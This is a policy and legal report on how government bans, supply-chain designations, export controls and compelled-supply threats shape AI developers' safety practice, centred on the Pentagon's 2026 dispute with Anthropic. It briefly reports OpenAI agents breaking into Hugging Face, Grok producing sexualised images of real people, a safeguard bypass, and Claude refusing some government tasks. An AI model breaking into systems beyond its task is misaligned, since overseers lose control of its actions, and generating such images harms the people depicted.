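# How government bans, designations and release orders affect AI developers' safety practice

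## What governments can do to an AI developer

Governments buy frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), control their export and can bar them from national markets. These powers let a state reward or penalize a developer (the company that trains a model and decides how to release it) for its safety decisions.

In a dispute with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) used or threatened to use several of these powers within a few months. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until that Friday to open Claude to unrestricted military use or risk losing the contract, according to the Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic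 ultimatum* (2026). Officials at the meeting also threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to use its software under a Cold War statute even without the company's consent, according to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026).

Anthropic kept its limits, and that Friday President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology and Hegseth announced the risk designation. In June the Commerce Department restricted two new Claude models over a different complaint, and Anthropic switched both off for every customer. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), a briefing by the research arm of the US Congress, ends with questions for legislators, including how government action against a company's safety measures might affect the industry's work on safety.

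### What safety practice covers

Safety practice is what a developer does to limit the harm its models cause. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, sorts the risks into four groups: deliberate misuse such as cyberattacks, unintended behaviour by the model, theft of models or user data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. The proposal covers the whole company as well as its products, because a model can do harm before anyone outside has access to it.

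Most release decisions start with testing, in which developers and outside experts look for dangerous abilities and ways around the safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in December 2025 that safeguards were improving but that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. But most third-party assessments rely on public information, according to Brundage and colleagues, and developers who grant deeper access do so under individual contracts whose terms are rarely public. A government that suspects a safeguard is weak may therefore have trouble checking.

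A use limit is a contract term or policy that forbids certain uses of a model, and the parties can remove it by signing a new contract. Anthropic's two use limits covered fully autonomous weapons, for which it considered current models too unreliable, and mass domestic surveillance of Americans, which it considered a violation of fundamental rights. A trained refusal is part of the model's own behavior, so removing it means changing the model. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an account of the litigation by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that Claude refused some tasks from government users and that Anthropic later fixed the problem.

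In a staged release, selected users get a model before the public does, or the public gets it with some capabilities held back. Anthropic did both with its Mythos models, which are unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. In April 2026 it gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners. In June it gave Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, and sold Fable 5, the same underlying model with more safeguards, to the public.

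Disclosure and pauses matter most after something has gone wrong. In August 2026 OpenAI published a technical report on how its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That month it also announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks.

### The instruments, from mildest to harshest

This section ranks government actions by how much they restrict a developer's freedom to do business. The ranking is only a rough guide to cost, since a large fine can cost more than losing a small contract.

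| Instrument | Who can order it | How fast it acts | Whom it reaches beyond the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The buying agency | At the next contract or renewal | Rivals that want the same business |
| Cancellation | The buying agency | Days to months | The agency's own users |
| Procurement ban | In the US, the President or Congress | Same day, often with a phase-out | Every agency under the ban, sometimes contractors |
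| Supply-chain risk designation | The Pentagon; under one statute also Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence | Days to weeks | Contractors, subcontractors and their vendors |
| Investigation and fine | Regulators, such as the European Commission | Months to years | Few, unless the regulator also demands changes to the product |
| Market block | Regulators or courts | Hours to months | All users in the territory |
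| Export-control directive | In the US, the Commerce Department | Same day | Foreign nationals anywhere; in practice, possibly every customer |
| Compelled supply | In the US, the President or agencies acting for him | Days, but no US court has tested it on a frontier model's safeguards | Customers who lose their place in the queue |

Contract terms can weaken or strengthen a developer's safety practice. In January 2026 Hegseth directed that all the Pentagon's AI contracts include "any lawful use" language within 180 days (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*). Such a clause lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, whatever the developer's own policy. Brundage and colleagues instead recommend that governments make outside audits a condition of purchase, with the strongest requirements in fields such as health and defence.

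Buyers ordinarily end a deal by canceling the contract, and a large developer can often withstand the loss. Anthropic's contract had a ceiling of $200 million, while the company put its annual revenue, projected from current sales, at $14 billion that February. A procurement ban also ends sales to the rest of the government. Trump's order of February 27 gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out, and the General Services Administration, which runs shared purchasing for the US government, removed Anthropic from its AI platform and its schedule of long-term government-wide contracts.

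A supply-chain risk designation goes further because it requires other companies to help enforce it. It is a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems, and the Pentagon issued one against Anthropic under two statutes, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (Section 3252) and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). According to the National Law Review (2026), contractors under the FASCSA order should expect requests to certify that they do not use Claude, reviews of their suppliers and instructions to remove it, and they must also look for indirect uses. The scope of the duty was disputed. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any commercial business with Anthropic, and the company replied that the Pentagon had no authority over Claude outside defence contracts. According to the Congressional Research Service, some contractors stopped using Claude at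 once while others waited.

FASCSA's more familiar target is a supplier that might serve a foreign state. In autumn 2026 the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence all ordered the removal of products made by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the civilian order also covers products that other firms developed with DeepSeek's models. Homeland Security's reasons included known technical flaws and DeepSeek's obligation to give the Chinese government access. Better safeguards could fix the flaws but would not remove the obligation.

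Regulators can investigate and fine a developer without having a contract with it. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a general-purpose model, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, so an investigation can lead to the model's removal from the market. National regulators have moved faster. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI closed ChatGPT there for about four weeks. US lawmakers from both parties proposed a broader power in July 2026. Their bill would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems it judges capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch'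 On Risky Systems*.

An export-control directive forbids a company to give foreign nationals access to a named technology, and it can have wider effects than a market block. In June 2026, the Commerce Department's order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone on June 12 rather than sort users by nationality, and they stayed off until the department withdrew the restrictions on June 30. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. According to the law firm's analysis, the effects spread so far because companies had built the models into internal tools and automated workflows, and a foreign employee's use of such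 a tool could count as an export even if the employee never logged in to Claude.

Compelled supply is the harshest instrument because it removes the developer's last way to avoid all the contract measures, which is to give up the government's business. In the US, the power comes from Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950. The President can put government orders ahead of everyone else's. *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes how agencies routinely do this by attaching a priority rating and a delivery date to a purchase order. The President can also force a company to accept a contract and can allocate goods and services on his own conditions. Presidents have rarely used this wider power since the Korean War.

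In Rozenshtein's analysis, the government's power over a safeguard under the act depends on whether it asks for an existing product or a new one. If it wants Claude without the use limits, it can argue that the model stays the same and only the terms of sale change. Anthropic can reply that it doesn't sell Claude without limits to anyone, so this would be a new product. Rozenshtein thinks neither argument is conclusive, though the breadth of the statute favours the government. An order to retrain Claude so that it stops refusing looks much more like a demand for a new product, and by default companies may reject orders for items they do not supply. Such an order would also raise an unsettled free-speech question, since a developer's training choices may count as expression.

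If he is right, a safeguard in the model has better legal protection against compulsion than one in the contract, so a developer who fears an order has some reason to prefer trained refusals. But under designation law, refusals can count against the developer. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, counted Claude's earlier refusals among the evidence of risk when it upheld the FASCSA designation in September 2026.

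The Defense Production Act requires the President to find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to defence, and that he cannot otherwise meet the military's needs without real hardship in the civilian market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A House committee voted 41–0 in April for a bill that would confine Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. This limit may restrain a president less than it seems to, since he declares national emergencies himself. The act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them. A stopgap law extended the defence production authority in September, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026).

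Hegseth's threat could work even without a winning legal case, because refusing an order carries criminal penalties. Rozenshtein suggests that legal uncertainty may have been the aim. He also thinks the two threats contradict each other, because one treated Claude as a danger to the military's supply chain and the other treated it as essential to the military.

### What a measure punishes

A government can use the same instrument against a developer for quite different reasons. It may consider the developer's safeguards too strict for its own needs as a buyer, or too weak to protect the public. It may also fear what the model can do, regardless of the safeguards.

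The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic is a case in which a developer's safeguards were too strict for the buyer. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said on CNBC in November 2026 that "they don't want to do the things that we need them to do". In the transcript in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost on a political site, he also argues that the Pentagon's suppliers are weapons developers, so software they may not use for weapons work leaves a gap in the supply chain. A buyer could hold this view without opposing AI safety. But the limits Michael described, on battlefield management and weapons development, are much broader than the two exceptions Anthropic says it asked for, and his argument is weaker if Anthropic's account is accurate.

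The June export order may have been a response to what the models could do, and not only to weak safeguards. Anthropic says officials were worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that kept Fable 5 from certain cybersecurity tasks, a problem the company called narrow. A developer can respond to that concern by improving its safeguards. But the bypass does not easily explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, which a small group was already using with some of those safeguards lifted. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts thought the aim was to keep Mythos out of the Chinese government's hands, which would mean officials feared the capability itself. The shutdown bill would also apply a test based on what a system is capable of, according to Law360.

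Other developers will adjust to whatever they believe the state punished. A rival that thinks Anthropic was punished for being strict has a reason to accept all-lawful-uses clauses and to train fewer refusals into models for government customers. If it thinks the June order punished a weak safeguard, it should test harder for bypasses before release, though it may also become slower to admit finding one. If the state was punishing the model's capability, extra safeguards offer little protection, and a developer does better to show its model to officials early or to keep quiet about what it can do.

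Another reading of the designation is that the government was really punishing Anthropic for arguing in public. Judge Rita Lin, who struck down the Section 3252 designation in August, found that it rested on "a desire to make a public example" of the company. A developer that reads it this way might keep its use limits but stop discussing them publicly.

Officials have given developers little explanation for their actions. Anthropic said in June that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, and the Pentagon's order against DeepSeek gives no reasons. In October Michael vowed to use export controls, among other tools, against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. A developer that receives the next export order may be unable to tell whether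 to strengthen its safeguards or loosen its terms of service.

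## Bans and buying rules up to January 2026

Before the Pentagon dispute, developers could better guess what a government would punish. Regulators had blocked several chatbots over privacy or harmful images, and most of those blocks ended within weeks, after the developer changed the product. Developers that limited military use had lost some business and drawn some public criticism. The best-known precedent was Google, which left a Pentagon project in 2018 and was winning Pentagon contracts again a few years later.

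### Google and Project Maven

In September 2017 Google signed an 18-month contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to use AI to analyse video from the military's 1,100 drones and better target strikes against the Islamic State. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google took the work through a contractor, ECS Federal, to conceal its role. Executives played the deal down as worth $9 million, but the company expected it to grow to $250 million a year.

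The press revealed the contract in March 2018. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter against it and at least a dozen resigned, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). On June 1 Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would let the contract expire in March 2019 and not sign another. The pressure came from Google's staff and from academics, and the Pentagon kept the service until the contract ended.

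Google then published AI principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Google applied these limits by turning down projects. Anthropic later set similar limits on use, but wrote them into a contract it wanted to keep.

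In October 2018 Google decided not to bid for a larger contract, the Pentagon's JEDI cloud deal, which was worth billions of dollars. In a statement carried by Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*, the company said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles, and that parts of the contract required government certifications it did not have. Since Google might have struggled to win without the certifications, the use limits account for only part of the lost business.

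Officials complained about Google in 2019, but the government did not follow with a designation or procurement ban. At a Senate hearing that March, acting Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan said the company had shown a "lack of willingness to support" Pentagon programmes. General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, agreed with Senator Josh Hawley that Google's work in China directly benefited the Chinese military, according to *In Exchange with Hawley, Chair of Joint Chiefs* (2019), published by Hawley's office. They argued that the Chinese state can take whatever a company develops in China, so a firm that works there and declines work at home shifts the military balance. President Trump made the same accusation on Twitter two days later. He then met Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and announced that Pichai was "totally committed" to the US military, according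 to Military Times (2019).

Google soon returned to Pentagon contracting, with its weapons pledge still in place. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose it as one of four suppliers for the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a contract for cloud services covering unclassified, secret and top secret work, according to Lopez (2022), in *Department Names Vendors to Provide Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability*.

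Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance in February 2025. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) notes that the change came a few weeks after Pichai attended Trump's inauguration. Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika explained the change in a blog post, writing that there was a global competition for AI leadership, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that supports national security. No law or order required the change. It may have been an attempt to please the new administration, but Google had been rebuilding its military business for years and had its own commercial reasons.

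A former Google employee who resigned over Maven says in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) that the company afterwards shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. If she is right, Maven made another staff revolt less likely and made it harder for staff to defend a use limit from inside the company, even though the government had punished nobody.

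### Italy's block of ChatGPT

Italy was the first Western country to block a major chatbot. On March 20, 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order that led OpenAI to shut off ChatGPT in Italy. The Garante objected to the breach, the lack of a legal basis for training on personal data, false statements about real people, and the lack of age checks.

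OpenAI reopened the service on April 28. By then it had published a fuller explanation of how it used personal data, given Europeans a form to object to its use in training, and begun asking Italian users to confirm their age. The Garante let the service return before OpenAI had met its demands for a proper age-verification system and a public information campaign.

The investigation went on for another year and a half. In December 2024 the Garante announced a fine of €15 million and ordered OpenAI to run a six-month campaign in the Italian media to explain how ChatGPT collects data. The Garante found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on users' personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not told people enough about it, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The law firm ADVANT Nctm lists further breaches, including OpenAI's failure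 to notify the authority of the March 2023 leak, to verify users' ages, and to run the information campaign the Garante had ordered earlier. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times the company's revenue in Italy for the period.

The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it on March 18, 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), which describes the fine as the only final penalty of its kind in Europe under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. WSGR's *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026), a US law firm's notice about its client's win, reports that the judgment also struck down the order to run a media campaign.

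OpenAI raised ten grounds of appeal. The court upheld the first, on jurisdiction, and did not rule on the others, so it never decided whether OpenAI had broken the law. The trade publication PPC Land reports that the court found Italy had no right to judge the company. OpenAI had no office in the EU when the leak happened, but it set up its European headquarters in Ireland during the Italian investigation. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its European headquarters usually leads on cross-border cases.

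For a developer, the emergency order mattered much more than the fine. The order immediately shut OpenAI out of a national market and led to changes within a month. The fine came 21 months after the leak, was small for a company of OpenAI's size, and was overturned on appeal. A developer that studied the case would have learned to make changes quickly when a regulator blocks its product and to contest the fine later.

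### The DeepSeek bans

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and within days its chatbot app was one of the most downloaded in the world. Governments soon began to ban the app from official devices. Taiwan told public bodies not to use it, Texas banned it from state devices at the end of January, and Australia ordered all federal agencies on February 4 to remove it from their systems. Several South Korean ministries and the state of New York also banned it in February. In the US Congress, members of both parties introduced a bill to ban it from federal devices.

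The governments cited data security as the reason for the bans. DeepSeek stores users' data in China, so an official who pastes a document into the app may be giving it to the Chinese state. Australia's Home Affairs department called this an unacceptable security risk. The concern did not depend on proven misuse. In January the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database containing chat records open to anyone on the internet. DeepSeek quickly secured it, but governments still banned the app.

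These device bans had no end date, and governments did not lift the main ones. In autumn 2026 the US added the FASCSA orders. The bans caused governments little inconvenience because their staff could use other chatbots, and the public could still use DeepSeek. Its models are free to download, so an agency that wanted one could run it on its own servers without sending data to China. Australia's order covered DeepSeek's own apps and services, where the data risk is clearest.

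In February 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator had DeepSeek suspend new downloads of its public app because the company had not complied with Korean privacy law. The regulator later found that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including what they typed, to companies in China and the US without the users' consent. DeepSeek appointed a local representative, rewrote its privacy policy and let users refuse the use of their data for training. The app returned to Korean stores on April 28, a little over two months after it left. In Italy, by contrast, DeepSeek told the privacy regulator, the Garante, that European law did not apply to it, and the Garante ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data.

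The consumer app came back after changes, but ministries in the same country kept it off their machines. DeepSeek could follow the rules the privacy regulator wanted it to follow, but the ministries were worried about who could compel the company, which a new privacy policy doesn't change.

### The blocks of Grok

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into his social network, X. In the last days of 2025, users found that Grok would edit photographs of real people to undress them or put them in sexual poses, and would post the results publicly. The targets were mostly women, and some were children. xAI had few safeguards against this. On January 9, 2026, it limited image generation through Grok on X to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could make such images, but subscribers could still make them.

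Indonesia blocked Grok the next day, and Malaysia followed on January 11. Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, called nonconsensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights and dignity. Malaysia's communications regulator said X and xAI had responded to its notices by relying mainly on users to report abuse. The regulator thought this put the burden on victims and did not address the tool's design.

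In mid-January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people into revealing clothing, and that it would block the creation of such images where they are illegal. Malaysia lifted its 12-day block on January 23, after talks with the company about the new measures. Indonesia lifted its block after about three weeks, on February 1, on condition that the company kept its promises.

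The two blocks do not fully explain the change. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation on January 12 under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. California's attorney general opened another on January 14. The European Commission followed on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and is separate from the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. X probably worried less about losing users in Indonesia and Malaysia than about fines in Europe. But the blocks took effect within hours, and the inquiries were still running after both blocks had ended.

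In the US, by contrast, Hegseth announced on January 12, while both blocks were in force, that the Pentagon would add Grok to its internal AI platform. As a buyer, he wanted models that would not refuse lawful military work on what he regarded as ideological grounds. Grok's problems with images of women and children had no visible effect on the decision.

### What the US government asked of the models it bought

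The Pentagon had already agreed in 2025 to buy from developers with very different approaches to safety. On July 14 its AI office, the CDAO (2025), announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build agents for military, intelligence and office work. Each contract was worth up to $200 million, but none of the four developers was guaranteed the full sum.

Anthropic described its award as a two-year prototype agreement under "other transaction" authority. Such agreements fall outside most ordinary procurement rules, so more of their terms can be negotiated. Anthropic used that freedom to keep limits on weapons and surveillance. SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon aims to bolster national security with major investments* (2025) noted that xAI won its award shortly after Grok had made headlines for promoting Nazi ideology. Neither strict use limits nor an embarrassing failure of safeguards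 prevented a developer from winning an award in the summer of 2025.

On July 23 Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", directing agencies to buy only large language models that meet two principles. A model must be "truth-seeking", meaning it should put accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty. It must also be ideologically neutral, and the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as the main example of a dogma that developers should not build in. The stated reason was that officials and citizens rely on these systems for facts, and that some developers had distorted the facts on purpose. The order's best-known example was an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, as Google's Gemini had done in 2024.

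The order made a model's trained behaviour a condition of sale. Contracts must include the two principles, and if an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke them and did not fix the problem, the vendor pays for the system's removal. But a vendor can comply by disclosing its instructions to the model and its test results, and agencies can make exceptions for national security systems. The White House budget office issued its guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their buying procedures, so agencies had barely applied the order when the dispute with Anthropic began.

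The order's effect on safety practice depends on how officials interpret "neutral". Developers train models to avoid stereotypes and to refuse some requests about race or sex, which they usually consider harm reduction but an official might consider ideology. The order does not mention weapons or surveillance, and it does not forbid use limits. But it gave the administration language it could use to object to refusals, and officials close to David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had reportedly examined whether Claude was "woke".

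Gizmodo, citing a September 2025 Semafor report, wrote that Anthropic's usage policy was frustrating the FBI, the Secret Service, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Among other restrictions, the policy barred customers from tracking a person's location or communications without consent. From the agencies' point of view, a private company was deciding which lawful police work they could do with a tool the government had paid for.

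Anthropic did allow some exceptions. Under its *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), it may adjust its restrictions for a government customer, for example to permit lawful foreign intelligence analysis, but the limits on weapons and domestic surveillance stay in place. That text dates from March 2026, after the break with the Pentagon, so the 2025 terms may have differed in detail.

The complaints had not yet led to penalties. In August 2025 the General Services Administration put Claude on its list of approved AI products, and Anthropic offered it to all three branches of government for a dollar. In October Sacks accused the company of using fear to win regulation that would favour it. Anthropic kept its limits and its Pentagon contract through the end of the year.

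### What a developer could expect in January 2026

A developer could have concluded from this history that if regulators blocked a product because its safeguards were weak, the block would be short and would end when the product changed. It could also have concluded that setting strict use limits would lose it a contract at most.

The rule about blocks fits ChatGPT in Italy, Grok in both countries, and the DeepSeek app in South Korea. These blocks lasted between 12 days and about ten weeks. But the Italian regulator later fined OpenAI for things it had already partly fixed, and only a court ended that. "Weak safeguards" also only loosely describes the Italian case. Age checks are a safeguard against harm to children, but the legal basis for training data concerns how OpenAI built the model, so no filter on the model's answers would have settled it.

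The bans on using DeepSeek on government devices were an exception. They lasted because they were based on DeepSeek's ties to the Chinese state. American developers had reason to think such bans would not affect them, because all the governments that imposed them were worried about China, and the US had not publicly used a supply-chain designation against an American AI company.

Weak safeguards also posed little risk to a developer's sales to the US government. xAI won Pentagon business after one scandal and expanded it during another. Although a developer that sold mainly to consumers had good reason to fear a lapse like Grok's, one that sold mainly to the Pentagon had more reason to worry about refusals.

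There is much less evidence that developers lose at most a contract when they set use limits. Google is the only clear case of a developer that turned down military work on principle, and it left by choice at the end of a small contract. The Pentagon could buy elsewhere, and Microsoft said in October 2018 that it would sell the military AI. Anthropic's experience in 2025 also supports this, but it covers only six months of a two-year agreement.

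Based on this record, a developer that refused new military terms in January 2026 would reasonably have expected to lose a contract worth at most $200 million, face angry criticism from officials, and be able to bid again later. But that forecast relied heavily on the case of Google, whose position was easier because it had offered to leave. Anthropic wanted to stay and keep its limits, and its model, Claude, was already running on the military's classified networks when talks over it failed.

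## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, January to March 2026

The talks that ended in the designation began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its internal platform for commercial AI models. Officials told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept an all-lawful-uses clause that also covered contractors and their subcontractors. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

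Much of the record became public because Anthropic later sued. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts, including three months of emails between Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon.

By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon already allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two remaining limits, and it could not see what the military typed into the model. A monitoring tool in Claude Gov, the version for national security users, recorded a risk score for each prompt, but it could not block anything and Anthropic could not read the scores.

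### The January strategy

On January 9, Hegseth signed the Pentagon's AI strategy, one of three memoranda the department issued that day, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The strategy was issued under the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, the Department of War (2026). In it, Hegseth set up seven fast-moving projects, including one to build AI agents for tasks from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. He wanted soldiers to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a main criterion for future purchases. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that a model may not do what people intend.

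The demand for an all-lawful-uses clause appears in the memo's passage on "responsible AI". In that passage, Hegseth objected to ideological "tuning" that makes a model's answers less truthful, and to usage policies that limit lawful military applications. He gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put the clause into every AI contract. He also told the Pentagon's AI office to bring existing AI policy into line with the memo.

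This left Michael little room to compromise, because an exception for Anthropic would have broken the secretary's new rule. It also gave Anthropic a reason to want its limits in the contract. The Pentagon has had a policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012, but a secretary can rewrite a department policy without asking Congress or a supplier.

The private talks stayed polite while both sides argued in public. On January 15 Amodei sent Michael a detailed explanation of the limits. He said they came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail and did not question the military's expertise. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Amodei also published an essay in January that called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and Hegseth told the press that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

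### The question about Venezuela

In February, Axios reported that the US military had used Claude in its operation in Venezuela. An Anthropic executive had asked one of the military's software suppliers about Claude's part in an operation, and the Pentagon learned of the question. Press accounts identified the operation as the one in Venezuela.

Michael later cited the incident as evidence against the company, writing that during active military operations, Anthropic's leaders had questioned a use that their contract clearly allowed. An officer who depends on a supplier might reasonably worry that it will refuse next time. But according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the record does not show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the task, objected to the operation or had some other concern. Michael identified no attempt by Anthropic to stop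 the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to it.

The incident matters for safety practice because a developer that cannot see how a customer uses its model can only learn about problems by asking. If officials treat questions as a sign of disloyalty, other developers have a reason not to ask.

### The February deadline

According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" when he met the company's leaders on February 24, and called their concerns "understandable". He added that the Pentagon had many other vendors, and that none of them had raised such concerns or would ever hold a veto over it. The government did not dispute this account. Heck also said that Hegseth did not describe the models as unsafe or open to tampering. He set a deadline of about 5 p.m. on February 27, more than four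 months before the one in his own memo.

Heck's account confirms press reports that Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which he presented as the alternative to a supply-chain risk designation. The Pentagon never carried out its threat to use the Act.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote on February 26 that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He accepted that the Pentagon could choose its contractors and promised to keep Claude available during a handover for as long as the military needed it. The Pentagon could have let Anthropic leave at this point, as it had let Google leave in 2018.

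Trump announced the government-wide ban at 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline. He accused Anthropic of trying to make the military obey the company's terms of service instead of the Constitution, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation, accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal", and required it to keep serving the military for up to six months. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

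The formal findings came after the announcement. Michael finished a four-page memorandum on the risk on March 2, and Hegseth signed the designation on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Hegseth's letter notifying Anthropic of its designation under Section 3252 arrived at 8:48 that evening, according to the company's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). Anthropic received a separate notice under FASCSA the same day.

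Michael's email is hard to reconcile with his memorandum of two days earlier, which called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". He may have thought that a signed contract would remove the threat. But the government later argued in court that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed, a risk that a deal would not have removed.

### What the two statutes require

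Both laws let officials skip the usual procedure for barring a contractor. They differ in whom they cover and in how much warning the supplier gets.

| | Section 3252 | FASCSA (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Defense Secretary or the secretary of the Army, Navy or Air Force | The head of an executive agency, including the Pentagon |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
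| What it protects | National security systems and the information technology bought for them | Information technology and telecommunications more generally |
| Advice needed first | Consultation with procurement or other relevant officials | A joint recommendation from the agency's chief acquisition and information officers |
| Warning to the supplier | None | Notice and 30 days to respond, unless the case is urgent |

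Congress passed the law behind Section 3252 in 2010 because it feared that a global technology industry had left military systems open to attack. That section of the US Code, *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*, applies only when an adversary may try to sabotage a covered system, plant a harmful function in it or "otherwise subvert" it, in order to spy on it or make it work worse. Covered systems are those used for purposes such as intelligence, military command and weapons. The section does not define "adversary". Pentagon instructions from 2012 described the danger as coming from foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements", a description that does not obviously fit an American company that openly refuses a contract term.

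Before acting, the secretary must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must then send Congress a summary of the risk assessment and say which less intrusive measures he considered. In his letters to the congressional committees, Hegseth asserted that such measures would not work but did not discuss any.

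Until December 2024, the section required the secretary to get a joint recommendation from two senior officials that the risk was "significant", based on an assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Congress replaced this with a duty to consult, though the Pentagon's own regulations still call for the intelligence assessment. Hegseth had a joint recommendation from his acquisition under secretary and his chief information officer, but the reasons attached to it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the same time.

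The secretary can also keep the reasons for an exclusion secret. If he does, no federal court can review the action, and neither can the Government Accountability Office, which hears complaints about federal contracts. The government filed its whole record on Anthropic publicly, so the dispute did not test this power.

FASCSA covers more suppliers because it does not require the risk to come from an adversary. Under the US Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*, the risk can come from any person who may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product to disrupt its use or spy on it. FASCSA also covers ordinary information technology, including cloud services. Under FASCSA, the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary, but it still had to show a risk of manipulation.

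FASCSA gives the supplier a chance to answer. The agency must normally tell the company that it is considering a recommendation and, as far as national security allows, what information the recommendation is based on. It must consider the company's reply before it decides. Like the defence secretary under Section 3252, the agency head must find that the exclusion is necessary and that milder measures are not reasonably available. The agency head must also state which purchases the decision covers, notify Congress and review the decision every year. An agency may not exclude a supplier solely because it is foreign-owned, and the power expires at the end of 2033.

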